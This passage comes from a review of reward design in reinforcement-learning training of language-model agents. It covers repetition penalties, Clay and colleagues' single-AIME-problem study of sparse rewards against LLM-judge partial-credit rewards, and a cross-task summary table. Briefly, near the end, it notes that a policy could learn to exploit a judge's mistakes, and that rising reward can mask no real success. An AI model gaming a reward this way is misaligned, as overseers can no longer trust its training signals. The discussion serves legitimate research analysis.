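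On WebShop, a simulated online store, the penalised agent repeated itself in 40.8% of steps and the GiGPO agent in 43.3%. Yet Dupty and colleagues report a success rate of 78.3% for their method, compared with 65.0% in GiGPO's original paper. Such a small difference in repetition can't explain much of the gap in success, so the algorithm or some other part of the setup probably does.

In MysteryPath, a penalty on exploratory moves taught small networks to stay where they were safe. This penalty on repeated replies instead discourages standing still, because standing still produces repeats. The program detects repeats by comparing the game's replies word for word, which works in ALFWorld because the game builds its replies from templates. If every reply contained the time of day, no two would match and the agent could loop without any penalty.

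### Paying for partial progress

"Dense reward" can also mean extra credit with no step cost at all. In Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0.$$

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. The pair (0, 0) is in both groups, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The sparse reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. The dense reward uses a second language model as a judge, which gives increasing credit for each of five known parts of the solution.

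Clay and colleagues trained three versions of the model: the ordinary model, one they had already trained on the correct answer, and one they had already trained to avoid it. The table shows how often each version solved the problem in 128 attempts.

| Reward | Studied the answer | Ordinary model | Trained to avoid the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
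| Dense | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The ordinary model did far better with partial credit, which lets training reinforce a correct factorisation even when the model then miscounts the pairs. The two rewards worked equally well for the model that had already been trained on the answer, because it succeeded often enough for training to reinforce its correct solutions.

The result doesn't contradict the view, associated with Yue and colleagues, that training only makes a model better at finding solutions it can already produce, though Clay and colleagues argue that it does. A model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts has about a 99% chance of at least one success in 128, so it could already produce this solution, and the version that started at zero did not improve.

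That version's average dense reward rose to about 0.6 from partial credit alone, while it never gave the right answer. Someone watching only the reward would have seen steady improvement.

The sparse reward might also have worked with more time. A second experiment trained models to produce a particular film quotation. With a sparse reward, a model that started at 3.5%, close to the ordinary model's starting point on the mathematics problem, made no visible progress for 40 steps and then reached 99.9%. A smaller model that started at 0.5% reached only 10% with the sparse reward, but nearly 50% with a dense reward based on how many letters in its output would have to change to match the quotation.

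In that experiment, the dense reward, which gives partial credit, led to fewer exact matches than the sparse one when the model had already studied the quotation. Clay and colleagues suggest this is because the dense reward is almost as high for a near miss as for the exact words. The sparse reward also included a length penalty to stop the model from rambling until it produced the quotation, so the amount of partial credit is not the only difference between the two rewards.

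The judge's accuracy matters a great deal on the mathematics problem. Clay and colleagues could list the useful steps in advance because they trained on one problem with a known solution. Training on thousands of problems would require a judge that can recognise useful steps in solutions no one has written down, and a policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### The results together

The experiments penalize different things and change the reward in different ways, so their effects can't be averaged. In the table, an arrow points from the first reward to the second.

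| Task | Unit charged | Change in reward | Effect on accuracy | Effect on cost | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | Step | Sparse → dense, with −0.1 per step | GRPO 28.7% → 60.9%; GiGPO 63.8% → 47.7%; PPO* 35.4% → 29.2%; Turn-PPO 78.1% → 78.7%; VETTA 84.9% → 80.7% | Not reported | One training run for each result |
| AppWorld, 4B to 35B | Turn, through a discount | γ = 0.95 → γ = 1 | Up about 3, 10 and 13 points | More turns; 24.1 → 31.2 on hard requests for 9B | Both versions also reward progress |
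| Database queries, 7B | Attempt, through a decay | Halved per attempt → no decay | BIRD 64.3% → 47.5%; Spider 87.1% → 61.3% | More attempts in training | The improvement bonus favours a wrong first query |
| Mathematics with Python, 7B | Tool call | Correctness only → −0.05 per call if correct | 51.9% → 50.8% | 5.1 → 1.7 calls | Extra training and larger groups with the charge |
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | Repeated reply | No penalty → 1/40 of the success reward | 39.1% → 57.8% in familiar scenes | Repeats 59.3% → 37.0% | One training run for each setting |
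| One AIME problem, 7B | None | Sparse → credit for five parts of the solution | 10.2% → 92.2% | Not reported | No step cost; training and testing on the same problem |
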